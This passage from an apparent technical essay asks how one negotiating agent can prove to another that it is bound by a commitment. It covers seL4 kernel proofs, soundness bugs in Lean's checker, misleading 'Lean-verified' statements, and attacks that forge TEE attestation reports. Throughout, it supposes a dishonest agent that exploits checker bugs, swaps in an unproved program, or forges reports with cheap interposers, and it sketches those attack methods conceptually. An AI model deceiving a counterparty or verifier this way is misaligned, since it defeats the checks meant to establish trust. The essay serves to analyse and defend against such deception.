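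The key is protected only if the system is set up correctly. When seL4 starts, it gives capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which creates the other components and passes capabilities on to them. If the initial program gives Linux a capability for the key's page, a correct kernel will let Linux read the key. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that a system built on a verified kernel does not automatically enforce isolation. B therefore has to check which components hold which capabilities at the start. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a language for specifying this initial distribution and, for some platforms, a verified program that sets up the machine according to the specification.

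Isolation is also useless if A's owner has a copy of the key from before the machine started, so the commitment program should generate the key itself. The program could still send the key to somebody over its channel to the outside world, because seL4 doesn't stop a program from giving away its own secrets. The commitment property needs an extra clause to rule this out.

### From specification to C code

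Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification says. They described the kernel at three levels of detail, all in the proof assistant Isabelle. The part that decides which program runs next shows how the levels differ:

- The abstract specification says what the kernel does. It allows the kernel to pick any program that is ready to run, or to stay idle.
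- The executable specification says how. It searches the programs in order of priority, and those with equal priority take turns.
- The C code does the same search with the linked lists and pointers that make it fast.

One description refines another if the second allows every behavior that the first allows. To prove refinement, Klein and colleagues used the same kind of simulation argument that Leroy used for CompCert. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

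The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel. In the model, a running program may change any state it can reach to any value, and may make any request of the kernel. The theorem therefore holds even if A's owner has written every other program on the machine to break in. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request eventually finishes, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

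Klein and colleagues put most of their work into proving more than 150 invariants, many about when the kernel can safely delete an object and reuse its memory. If the kernel reused a page while a program still held an old capability for it, that program could read whatever the next owner stored there, which might be A's key.

### Integrity and confidentiality

The 2009 theorem proves that seL4's implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification is secure. The same theorem could hold for a kernel whose specification let every program read every page of memory. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that seL4's specification isolates programs from one another.

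The integrity theorem concerns changes. Take a policy that states which components may change which objects, and suppose that the capabilities on the machine agree with it. Then:

*Whenever component c runs or makes a request of the kernel, every object is either the same afterwards as before, or one that the policy lets c change.*

The proof also shows that components can't use the kernel to gain more authority than the policy allows. If the policy lets only the commitment program write to its memory, no other component can change the 70.

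The confidentiality (or information-flow) theorem covers the secrecy of the key. Like the auction proofs of Barthe and colleagues, it compares two runs, here of machines that start out identical except for the commitment program's key. If the policy allows no information to flow from that program to Linux, everything visible to Linux must be the same in both runs.

Refinement alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the kernel ran one program next if the first bit of A's key was 0, and another if it was 1. The abstract specification permits either choice, so this kernel would refine it, but anyone who saw which program ran next would learn the first bit of the key. The confidentiality proof therefore has to rule out choices that could depend on secrets. In the proof, programs are divided into domains, which take turns on the processor in fixed time slices, whatever the programs do. The guarantee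 holds between domains, so A must put Linux and the commitment program in separate ones.

The commitment program also has to keep running to carry out a promise to pay, and seL4 has an availability theorem about access to resources. For example, when a program has the kernel create something, the memory comes from that program's own share and never from a common pool, so Linux can't use up the memory that the commitment program needs.

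### What the proof cost

The 2009 seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered about 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines of Isabelle long. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 on seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for another kernel would take 6 person-years.

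Early use of the kernel had revealed 16 defects in the C code before that part of the proof began, and the proof then revealed another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Heiser puts the proofs at well over a million lines by 2026, and notes that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have needed about 1,100 person-years. These figures come from proofs that people wrote mostly by hand, before AI agents could do much of the work.

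A and B don't have to do any of this work, because the code and proofs have been open source since 2014. But A can't change the kernel and keep the guarantee without verifying it again. One change that affected less than 5% of the code took Klein's team about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke assumptions throughout the rest of the proof.

### What the proof takes for granted

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. Compared with 2009, the compiler is the main item to have come off the list:

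| Assumed correct in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | Automatic tools check the compiled code on some processors |
| Assembly code | Still assumed; about 340 lines on Arm |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | Still assumed |
| Management of caches and address translation | Still assumed |
| Hardware | Still assumed |

The current list also includes direct memory access, or DMA, which lets devices such as network cards read and write memory without going through the processor. Capabilities don't restrict these devices. In the arrangement above, the network driver holds no capability for the key's page, but it could make the card read that page and send out its contents, or even overwrite the kernel.

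Many machines have an IOMMU, hardware that confines each device to certain pages of memory, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* says that none of the verified versions of seL4 take it into account. The alternative is to verify the driver, which looks feasible because an Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. B should ask for a proof about the driver as well as the one about the commitment program.

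The start-up assumption also covers software that runs before seL4. The proofs begin once the kernel is in memory and in a correct initial state, and firmware starts the process that puts it there. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) reports a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Someone who controls the firmware could load an altered copy of seL4, which the proofs would not cover.

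### Secrets that leak through time

The model behind the confidentiality theorem has no concept of time, but real programs can measure how long things take. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than the main one. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, illustrates how two isolated programs can affect each other through it. On A's machine, the attack would go as follows:

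1. Linux fills the cache with its own data.
2. The commitment program signs a message, and the data it uses pushes some of Linux's data out.
3. Linux reads its own data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the commitment program used.

If the signing code reads different places in memory depending on the key, Linux can gradually work out the key. Linux reads only pages that it has capabilities for, so the theorem does not rule out this attack.

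Two attacks published in January 2018, Meltdown and Spectre, challenged the hardware assumptions more seriously. Both exploit the fact that processors save time by executing instructions before determining whether they should run. If the instructions should not have run, the processor discards their results, but traces of the data remain in the cache. In Meltdown, a program tries to read the kernel's memory. The processor eventually blocks the read, but many chips have already used the data in the next few instructions, so the program can recover it by timing cache accesses. In Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions about which instructions will run next, so that another program briefly reads its own secrets and leaves similar traces.

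Klein and colleagues proved that a region of kernel memory appears in every program's address space, which is safe if the processor hides it. In their model, a forbidden read returns no data to the program. A chip vulnerable to Meltdown doesn't behave this way, although the theorem is still true of the model.

Faulty memory can undermine integrity too. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. A single flipped bit can turn 70 into 6. Heiser writes that no guarantees hold if an attacker can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

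A kernel can close many timing channels. *Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) presented a version of seL4 that gives each domain its own part of the larger caches. When the processor switches domains, the kernel clears the smaller caches and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the duration of the clearing reveals nothing. Ge tested this on Arm and x86 processors. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof is possible, but only for hardware that gives the kernel enough control over everything that affects timing.

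Sison's team planned to have the specification record every address the kernel touches while serving a domain, and to prove that all of them belong to that domain. The proof was still unfinished in June 2026. Until it is finished, A could reduce the risk by running only the commitment program and its driver on the machine, or by using signing code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key.

### What attackers and testers found

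According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. In the same period, people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including start-up code and the parts that manage hardware.

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) gives recent examples. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program with certain capabilities could crash the whole system by requesting a cache operation on a page that was no longer in use. The bug was in every earlier version, including the verified ones, because the proof takes cache operations for granted. A bug in the unverified version for x86-64 processors was more dangerous for B: a virtual machine and the software managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel, and from there they could read any key. The next release, which seL4 Foundation's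 *seL4 News* announced later in 2026, came after an audit of code that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems that it fixed.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016, in Quanta) reports that the attackers could easily have taken over the original system. After engineers rebuilt parts of it, the attackers had six weeks and started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not break out of that part. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a later flight in which malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some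 subsystems but didn't affect the helicopter's safe operation. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

The Little Bird tests resemble B's problem in that the attackers already controlled software on the machine, as A's owner would control Linux. But the attackers didn't own the helicopter, whereas A's owner chooses the hardware, can tamper with it, and decides which kernel to start. B therefore also needs evidence that A's machine is running seL4.

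Other verified systems have also tended to fail where proved code meets unproved code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers over a network. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unproved layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols. The researchers also built a testing toolkit aimed at these weak points, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

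B could test the code that passes messages to and from A's commitment program in the same way, but, as with compilers, the tests would catch accidental errors more reliably than sabotage.

### Which seL4?

A statement that A "runs seL4" tells B little unless A also says which version and processor it uses. The proofs had reached the following stages by late 2026:

| Processor | Behaves as specified | Integrity | Confidentiality | Compiled code checked |
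|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | no | no |

In August, Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, announced the newest of these proofs, which establishes confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. In June it had completed a correctness proof on RISC-V for a version of seL4 that can guarantee each program a share of the processor's time. That version would help A prove that it will pay B by a deadline, but the June proof doesn't include the security theorems.

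All the proofs apply to seL4 running on a single processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to machines that run a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Most servers have x86 processors with many cores, so A probably can't get the full guarantee on the machine it already has. But a program that compares offers with 70 needs very little computing power, so A could run it on a small, separate RISC-V board.

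## Can a false proof pass the checker?

Every guarantee so far depends on B's proof checker rejecting invalid proofs. A dishonest A needs to find only one soundness bug, which is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

A bug unrelated to offers or replies can still let A prove a false commitment, because in ordinary logic a single contradiction proves everything. Suppose a bug in how the checker handles lists lets A prove both that some statement P is true and that it is false. Since P has a proof, so does "P is true, or A's program rejects every offer below 70", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But A has also proved that P is false, so the second half follows. That half is the commitment property, and A could prove it the same way for a program that accepts every offer.

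Randy Pollack argued in 1996 that a bug in the compiler or computer underneath a proof checker is unlikely to make it accept a wrong proof. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues replied that an adversary makes this more likely, because someone who wants to cheat can study a copy of the checker and its compiler, find a bug, and design a proof to exploit it. In several years of using the proof system Twelf, they had found bugs that made it reject valid proofs but none that made it accept invalid ones, though they had never deliberately attacked it.

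### Trusting less code

A proof checker with no bugs can still accept an unsafe program if one of the rules it applies is wrong. By 2000 the trusted part of proof-carrying code had grown well beyond Necula and Lee's five-page typechecker. In SpecialJ, a system for Java that the two helped to build, it came to about 26,000 lines, including about 23,000 for the procedure that computes the verification condition and 700 of axioms about data types. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, report that League and colleagues showed one of SpecialJ's typing rules to be unsound.

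Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed to remove both the procedure and the typing rules from what the recipient trusts. The recipient instead writes down, in logic, what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. For the instruction that adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the sum in register 1, the definition is:

- register 1 afterwards = register 2 before + register 3 before;
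- every other register, and all of memory, stays the same.

As in Necula and Lee's abstract machine, the machine has no next step for an instruction that would break the policy, so a safe program never gets stuck. Necula and Lee used this idea to justify their method on paper, but here the program's author has to prove that the program never gets stuck. The author may still use typing rules, but has to prove each one from the definitions. An attempt to prove SpecialJ's unsound rule would have failed.

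Appel and colleagues then tried to build the smallest useful checker. Theirs needed 803 lines of C and 1,865 lines of definitions, 2,668 in all. Appel and Wang (2002) counted between about 48,000 and 229,000 trusted lines in four conventional Java systems in *JVM TCB*, including the software that supports a program while it runs. The checker calls no library functions, because an adversary might exploit a bug in one. It compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read them all and rule out a back door like Thompson's.

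Early Java browsers had roughly one security bug per 3,000 lines, according to figures that Appel and colleagues cite. At that rate, SpecialJ's 26,000 lines would contain about nine bugs, and the small checker's 2,668 lines would contain about one. This estimate is crude, and a single bug could still let A pass a false proof, but people can examine 2,668 lines far more thoroughly than 26,000.

The drawback was that a proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program. Wu and colleagues reduced proof size by letting the author send compact rules with a proof that the rules are sound. The recipient checks that proof once and can then use the rules to check much shorter proofs about individual programs. This added only 366 lines of trusted code.

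More than half of the remaining trusted lines describe the Sparc processor. If that description contained a mistake, the checker would still check proofs correctly, but the proofs would be about a processor different from the real Sparc.

### Behaviour that the proof leaves out

Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, examined what a program with a valid proof might still do. A proof shows that certain conditions hold at certain points in a program, but not that the program does nothing else. Two different programs can therefore satisfy the same proof, as when the table program from earlier added 2 instead of 1. Vanegue considered an ideal system in which each proof fits exactly one program, but acknowledged that two programs that behave identically would then need different proofs.

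B doesn't need anything so strict. Many programs reject every offer below 70, and B has no reason to care which of them A runs. The program's behavior outside bargaining matters to B only if it affects the deal, and a well-chosen commitment property covers any such effect.

Vanegue's other concern is more serious for B. Every proof is about a simplified model of a machine, and an adversary who writes the program can look for behavior of the real machine that the model omits. Vanegue advised against policies that let a program rewrite its own instructions or run data as code. If B's model assumed that instructions never change, for example, A could write a program in which a long message overwrites the comparison with 70, and the proof would still pass.

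Appel's definitions cover that trick, because in his model the processor fetches instructions from the same memory the program can write to. Vanegue considered the foundational approach more resistant than the original one, but still open to attack wherever its model of memory or the processor is incomplete.

### The Collatz "disproof"

In July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's own proof kernel and an independent checker (De Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

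The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with help from AI. It contained none of the placeholders that mark an unfinished proof, and Lean accepted it.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. The proof kernel mishandled certain definitions that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree defined as containing a list of smaller trees. In some cases it dropped part of such a definition before checking the rest, so nonsense in the dropped part went unnoticed. De Moura stresses that Lean's rules were sound and that the program had failed to apply them.

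Definitions in Lean normally pass through a front end that would have caught the nonsense. It translates the convenient notation people write in and checks the definitions before passing them to the proof kernel. But Lean also lets users write programs that construct definitions and send them directly to the kernel, and the false proof relied on such a program.

De Moura argues that restricting that feature, as some people suggested, would be no protection, because an attacker could still bypass the front end by writing Lean's stored files by hand or altering the computer's memory. The proof kernel therefore has to reject every bad definition by itself.

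The independent checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. It checked the part that Lean's proof kernel dropped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it fail to verify a name in another kind of expression. The false proof had that kind of expression in the place that Lean never inspected. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the fix came a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

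Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and soon released corrected versions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the proof kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which found more bugs. The developers fixed those too, and nanoda had caught all of them.

A quick fix protects B only if somebody reports the bug. Kumar published his result, and a disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract scrutiny. If A were dishonest, it would keep its bug secret, and a proof that a negotiating program rejects low offers would attract less scrutiny. A can also use AI to search for bugs as easily as Lean's developers can.

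### Using more than one checker

B's simplest defence is to run the proof through several checkers that different people wrote. A then needs a single proof that exploits a bug in every one of them. The Collatz case shows that this is possible, but it took two unrelated errors, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep every checker current. B also doesn't have to tell A which checkers it will use.

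A second checker adds less protection if it shares code or design with the first. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because its author, Mario Carneiro, had adapted the affected part from the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) reports that the two programs do the same things in the same order, so most of the bugs he discovered were in both. This similarity makes lean4lean useful for finding errors in the official kernel, but less useful as an independent check on proofs.

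A second checker also won't catch a bad definition. If B's definition of "reject" is wrong, every correct checker will accept a proof based on it. Appel and colleagues could easily run a proof through both Twelf and their own checker, but the checker was only a third of what they trusted. They had no second version of the logical rules and the theorem to be proved, which made up the rest.

B could also avoid the parts of a logic where bugs tend to occur. Carneiro reports that no one had found a soundness bug in the proof kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. Lean 4 added features for speed, including built-in arithmetic on large numbers, the nested definitions behind the Collatz bug, and the kind of expression that nanoda mishandled. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. A proof that a short program rejects offers below 70 doesn't need most of these features, so B could insist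 on a checker for a smaller logic.

### Tricks that need no bug in the proof kernel

A can also try to mislead B about what the proof kernel has checked. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. All seven passed Lean's ordinary build, which compiles a project and checks its proofs.

The other checks gave different results. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and most proofs need no more than three standard ones. A replay runs the stored proof through the proof kernel again. The last column gives the results from nanoda, which was set to allow only the three standard axioms.

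| What the file does | List of axioms | Replay | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly proves 2 + 2 = 4 | normal | accepts | accepts |
| Adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | shows the extra axiom | accepts | rejects |
| Leaves the proof unfinished | shows a placeholder | accepts | rejects |
| Switches off the proof kernel's check | normal | rejects | rejects |
| Uses a number system with only one number | normal | accepts | accepts |
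| Gives the plus sign a new meaning | normal | accepts | accepts |
| Omits a condition from the definition of "prime", so that 1 is prime | normal | accepts | accepts |

The tricks in the last three rows pass every automatic check because the proofs are valid. For instance, 2 + 2 = 5 is true in a system with only one number. Only someone who reads the statement and its definitions will notice that the system has one number, or that the definition of "offer" leaves out every amount below 70.

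The list of axioms exposed a more elaborate trick in September 2026. Ilunga published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot and exploits Lean's option to run compiled code during a proof. When a program requested a piece of text from a position far beyond the end, the result was empty by Lean's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

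The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers finished fixing it five days after the report. It was outside the proof kernel, and the false theorem's list of axioms included an extra entry for the compiled code. B can protect itself from such bugs by refusing any proof that relies on compiled code. Lean4lean doesn't support this feature, which Carneiro calls unsound by design.

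A list of axioms can't expose a soundness bug in the proof kernel, because a false proof that exploits such a bug needs no extra axiom. B also can't rely on a list that A's files helped to produce, because building a Lean project can run its author's code, which might interfere with the check or with the rest of B's computer. B should therefore build A's project in a sandbox, export the finished proof as data, and check that data in a fresh process that runs none of A's code. B should also confirm that the theorem in the data is the one B asked for.

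### Proving the checker correct

The checker is itself a program, so people can try to prove that it works. Roßkopf and Nipkow wrote a proof checker for Isabelle and proved that every theorem it accepts is provable in their formal definition of Isabelle's underlying logic. Their checker can handle developments of moderate size.

Carneiro is attempting the same for Lean. Lean4lean can already check all of Mathlib, Lean's large mathematics library, and takes 20–50% longer than the official proof kernel. Carneiro has proved that its central functions, which work out the type of an expression and decide whether two expressions are equal, follow Lean's rules. These proofs still depend on a few conjectures about the rules, partly because he found an error in one of his earlier proofs. They also don't yet cover the steps that add new definitions, or the type definitions involved in the Collatz bug.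 De Moura expects that trying to verify that part would have uncovered the bug.

The project had already found another soundness bug in this way. For each expression, Lean stores a 20-bit number that shows whether the expression contains certain variables. Carneiro couldn't prove that this number was always right, and he found that an extremely deeply nested expression could overflow the 20 bits and reset the number to zero. Lean would then treat an expression that contained a variable as if it had none, and he could use this to derive a contradiction. Ordinary tests would be unlikely to include such an expression, but an adversary could easily construct one. Lean's developers fixed the bug by making Lean crash instead of continuing with the wrong number.

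Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits what such projects can achieve. It states that a formal system that can express basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. Suppose somebody proved in Lean that a checker which accepts every valid Lean proof never accepts a proof of a contradiction. This would be a proof in Lean that Lean is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem can exist only if Lean is inconsistent.

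The theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that a checker follows Lean's rules correctly. Such a proof would rule out bugs like the Collatz one and the overflow, which were programming mistakes. The theorem also doesn't prevent a consistency proof from stronger assumptions. Carneiro had shown earlier that the rules of Lean 3 are consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added. That result doesn't directly cover all the features of Lean 4, and a sceptic could question the stronger assumptions. But B would gain little from a system that proved its own consistency, because an inconsistent system can prove that too.

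Even with a verified checker, B has to trust the compiler, the processor, and the software that checked the proof about the checker. Appel and colleagues expected any machine-checked proof about their small checker to rely on more trusted code than the checker contained. They still thought such a proof worthwhile, because it would give people another reason to believe the checker works.

### Checking proofs that AI wrote

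*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, sets out tests to apply before relying on AI-written Lean. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

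OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper. A counterparty who saw only that the code had passed could easily believe that Lean had checked the main result.

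Reading the statement can be a large job. Axiom Math's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable for an honest project, because a careless error would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. B can't rely on it, because A would choose an error that makes the statement easier to prove. But B's statement is far shorter, so B can read all of it.

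Buzzard's next test is whether the code compiles. He tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, in case the code did something harmful such as deleting his files, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a much larger machine, where it compiled. Borrowing a machine was reasonable in that case, but B shouldn't check A's proof on a computer that A controls, because A could make it report success whatever the proof contained.

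### Where the checker comes from

The buyers in Bai and colleagues' certified auctions faced the same problem, because they got their proof checker from the auctioneer. A dishonest auctioneer could send a program that prints "valid" for every file, and the buyer would be relying on the auctioneer's word, as if there were no proof.

Appel and colleagues let the adversary supply only the proof, because even one extra axiom could be used to prove any formula. B should likewise get its checker directly from the developers, or write a small one itself, and compile it with a compiler that A didn't supply.

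A can still help make the check faster. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, A can send its own rules for checking programs, and B's checker installs them only after verifying the proof that they are sound. *The Open Verifier Framework for Foundational Verifiers* (Chang, Chlipala and colleagues, 2005) describes a related approach, in which the recipient can check each untrusted program with a verifier suited to that program. A could then design a fast method for checking negotiating agents, and B could use it without trusting A.

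## How does the counterparty know the proved program is in charge?

In classical proof-carrying code, the recipient checks a program and then runs it. In Necula and Lee's experiment, the operating system that checked the packet filter's proof also started the filter, so it knew which filter was running. When A makes a commitment to B, however, A runs its own program on its own machine, where B can't see it. A could send B a valid proof about an honest program and then answer B's offers with a different program, which the proof doesn't constrain.

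B needs evidence for three separate claims:

- The proved program is running, and it is the one that answers B's offers.
- Nothing and nobody else, including A's owner, can make a deal for A.
- A can't replace the program before the talks are over.

These claims are about machines and the people who control them, so a proof about the code can't establish them. They can also be false in practice. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which developers impersonated their own AI agents for financial gain.

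### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software a distant machine has loaded. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that keeps software in encrypted memory, where even the machine's administrator cannot reach it. Intel's older version, SGX, protects individual programs. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes Intel's newer version, TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

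A and B could use a protected virtual machine like this:

1. A loads the commitment program, with the operating system it needs, into the virtual machine. The processor's trusted firmware computes a hash of what A loads, a short number that would almost certainly be different if even one byte were different. This number is the launch measurement.
2. The program generates a secret key and a matching public key. B sends it a random number, so that A can't reuse an old report.
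3. The processor issues a report that contains the measurement, the public key and B's number, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. B checks the signature, the certificate and the version of the firmware.
5. B works out what the measurement should be for the program A proved, and compares the two.
6. The program signs every reply with its secret key, and B checks each signature against the public key in the report.

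If A's proof is about source code, the comparison needs a reproducible build, which always turns the same source into the same bytes. Otherwise B could compile the right source and still get a hash that doesn't match. If the proof is about machine code, B can hash that code directly, but the measurement also covers whatever else A loaded with it.

On a commercial cloud, that can include software that outsiders can't rebuild. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by someone who works at Ritual, a company that uses this hardware, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes its boot firmware as a signed binary, without source code or a reproducible build, so B could confirm that A's machine started with Google's firmware and still not know what the firmware does. The cloud also supplies tables that describe the hardware, and these contain code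 that the guest operating system runs with access to all its memory. Google publishes no signed reference values for the tables, so B couldn't tell whether one of them changes the 70.

B must also be talking to the machine that the report describes. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. In all seven, an attacker could show a client a genuine server's report while connecting the client to a malicious server, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A could use this attack by keeping one honest machine just to produce reports. Signing every reply, as in step 6, should prevent this as long as the secret key never leaves the honest machine's protected memory.

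### Forging a report with a cheap device

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware, and a fourth followed a year later. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | under €50 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
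| WireTap | September 2025 | under $1,000 | The key that signs Intel SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | The keys behind Intel SGX and TDX reports; secret keys inside AMD SEV-SNP machines |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | The launch measurement in Intel TDX |

All four require physical access to the server. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM team work, warned that maintenance staff at a data centre could carry out that attack without leaving a trace. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that the WireTap device can be made from second-hand electronics. Once attackers had access to the server, WireTap took under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

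The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) exploited the fact that these processors' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. Software that signs a report first fills a table with precomputed values, then works through the secret key a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose an entry. The attackers recorded the encrypted form of every entry as it went into the table. When a chosen entry later passed between the processor and memory, they could recognise it without decrypting it. In a table with 16 entries, for example, a match with entry 11 would reveal that the next four bits of the key are 1011. They recovered an Intel key by watching a single signing operation.

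Chuang and colleagues could use that key to sign reports for software running without any protection. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in *DDRop* that needs no stolen key. They built an interposer that makes the memory module ignore selected writes. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. When Intel's firmware tries to clear a table that controls which memory a virtual machine can reach, the interposer blocks the write and leaves entries that the attacker has prepared. The attacker's virtual machine can then replace the record of its own launch measurement with that of an honest program, and the processor signs the result as a valid report. A could therefore run a program that accepts 50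 while B receives a genuine signature on the measurement of the program that A proved.

The manufacturers don't regard such attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view of Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and planned no fix for either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat this technology should protect against.

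Leaving physical attacks out may be reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a guarded building and worries about hackers. But B worries about A, who owns the machine and can open it at any time.

A would also have a motive to forge the report. If the parties are dividing $10,000, raising A's share from half to 70% is worth $2,000, so a $159 device could pay for itself in one deal. An honest commitment backed by the same report would persuade B equally well, but if B refuses to concede, an honest A gets nothing while a forger can still take $5,000. Attestation can be useful without being perfect, since B does better to concede whenever the probability that A is bound exceeds 0.4. But if forging is cheap and hard to detect, most committers have a reason to do it, and B shouldn't place much trust in a report from a machine in A's possession.

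### Attacks that need only software

The owner may not even have to open the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD reports using only software that the host controls. AMD's security design treats the motherboard's start-up firmware as untrusted, but that firmware still sets some of the rules for routing data inside the processor. The researchers changed those rules so that when AMD's security processor tried to set up the table that protects virtual machines, its writes went elsewhere. The security processor then continued as if the table were in place.

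AMD fixed this flaw. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest safe firmware version for each processor. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so B can reject reports from machines without the fix. But in September 2026, less than five months after AMD published that list, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on SEV-SNP. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, and it too can forge valid reports.

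B can keep its list of safe versions current, but this protects it only from reported flaws. If a dishonest A found a new one, it would keep the flaw secret, as it would a soundness bug in a proof checker.

### Who has the machine?

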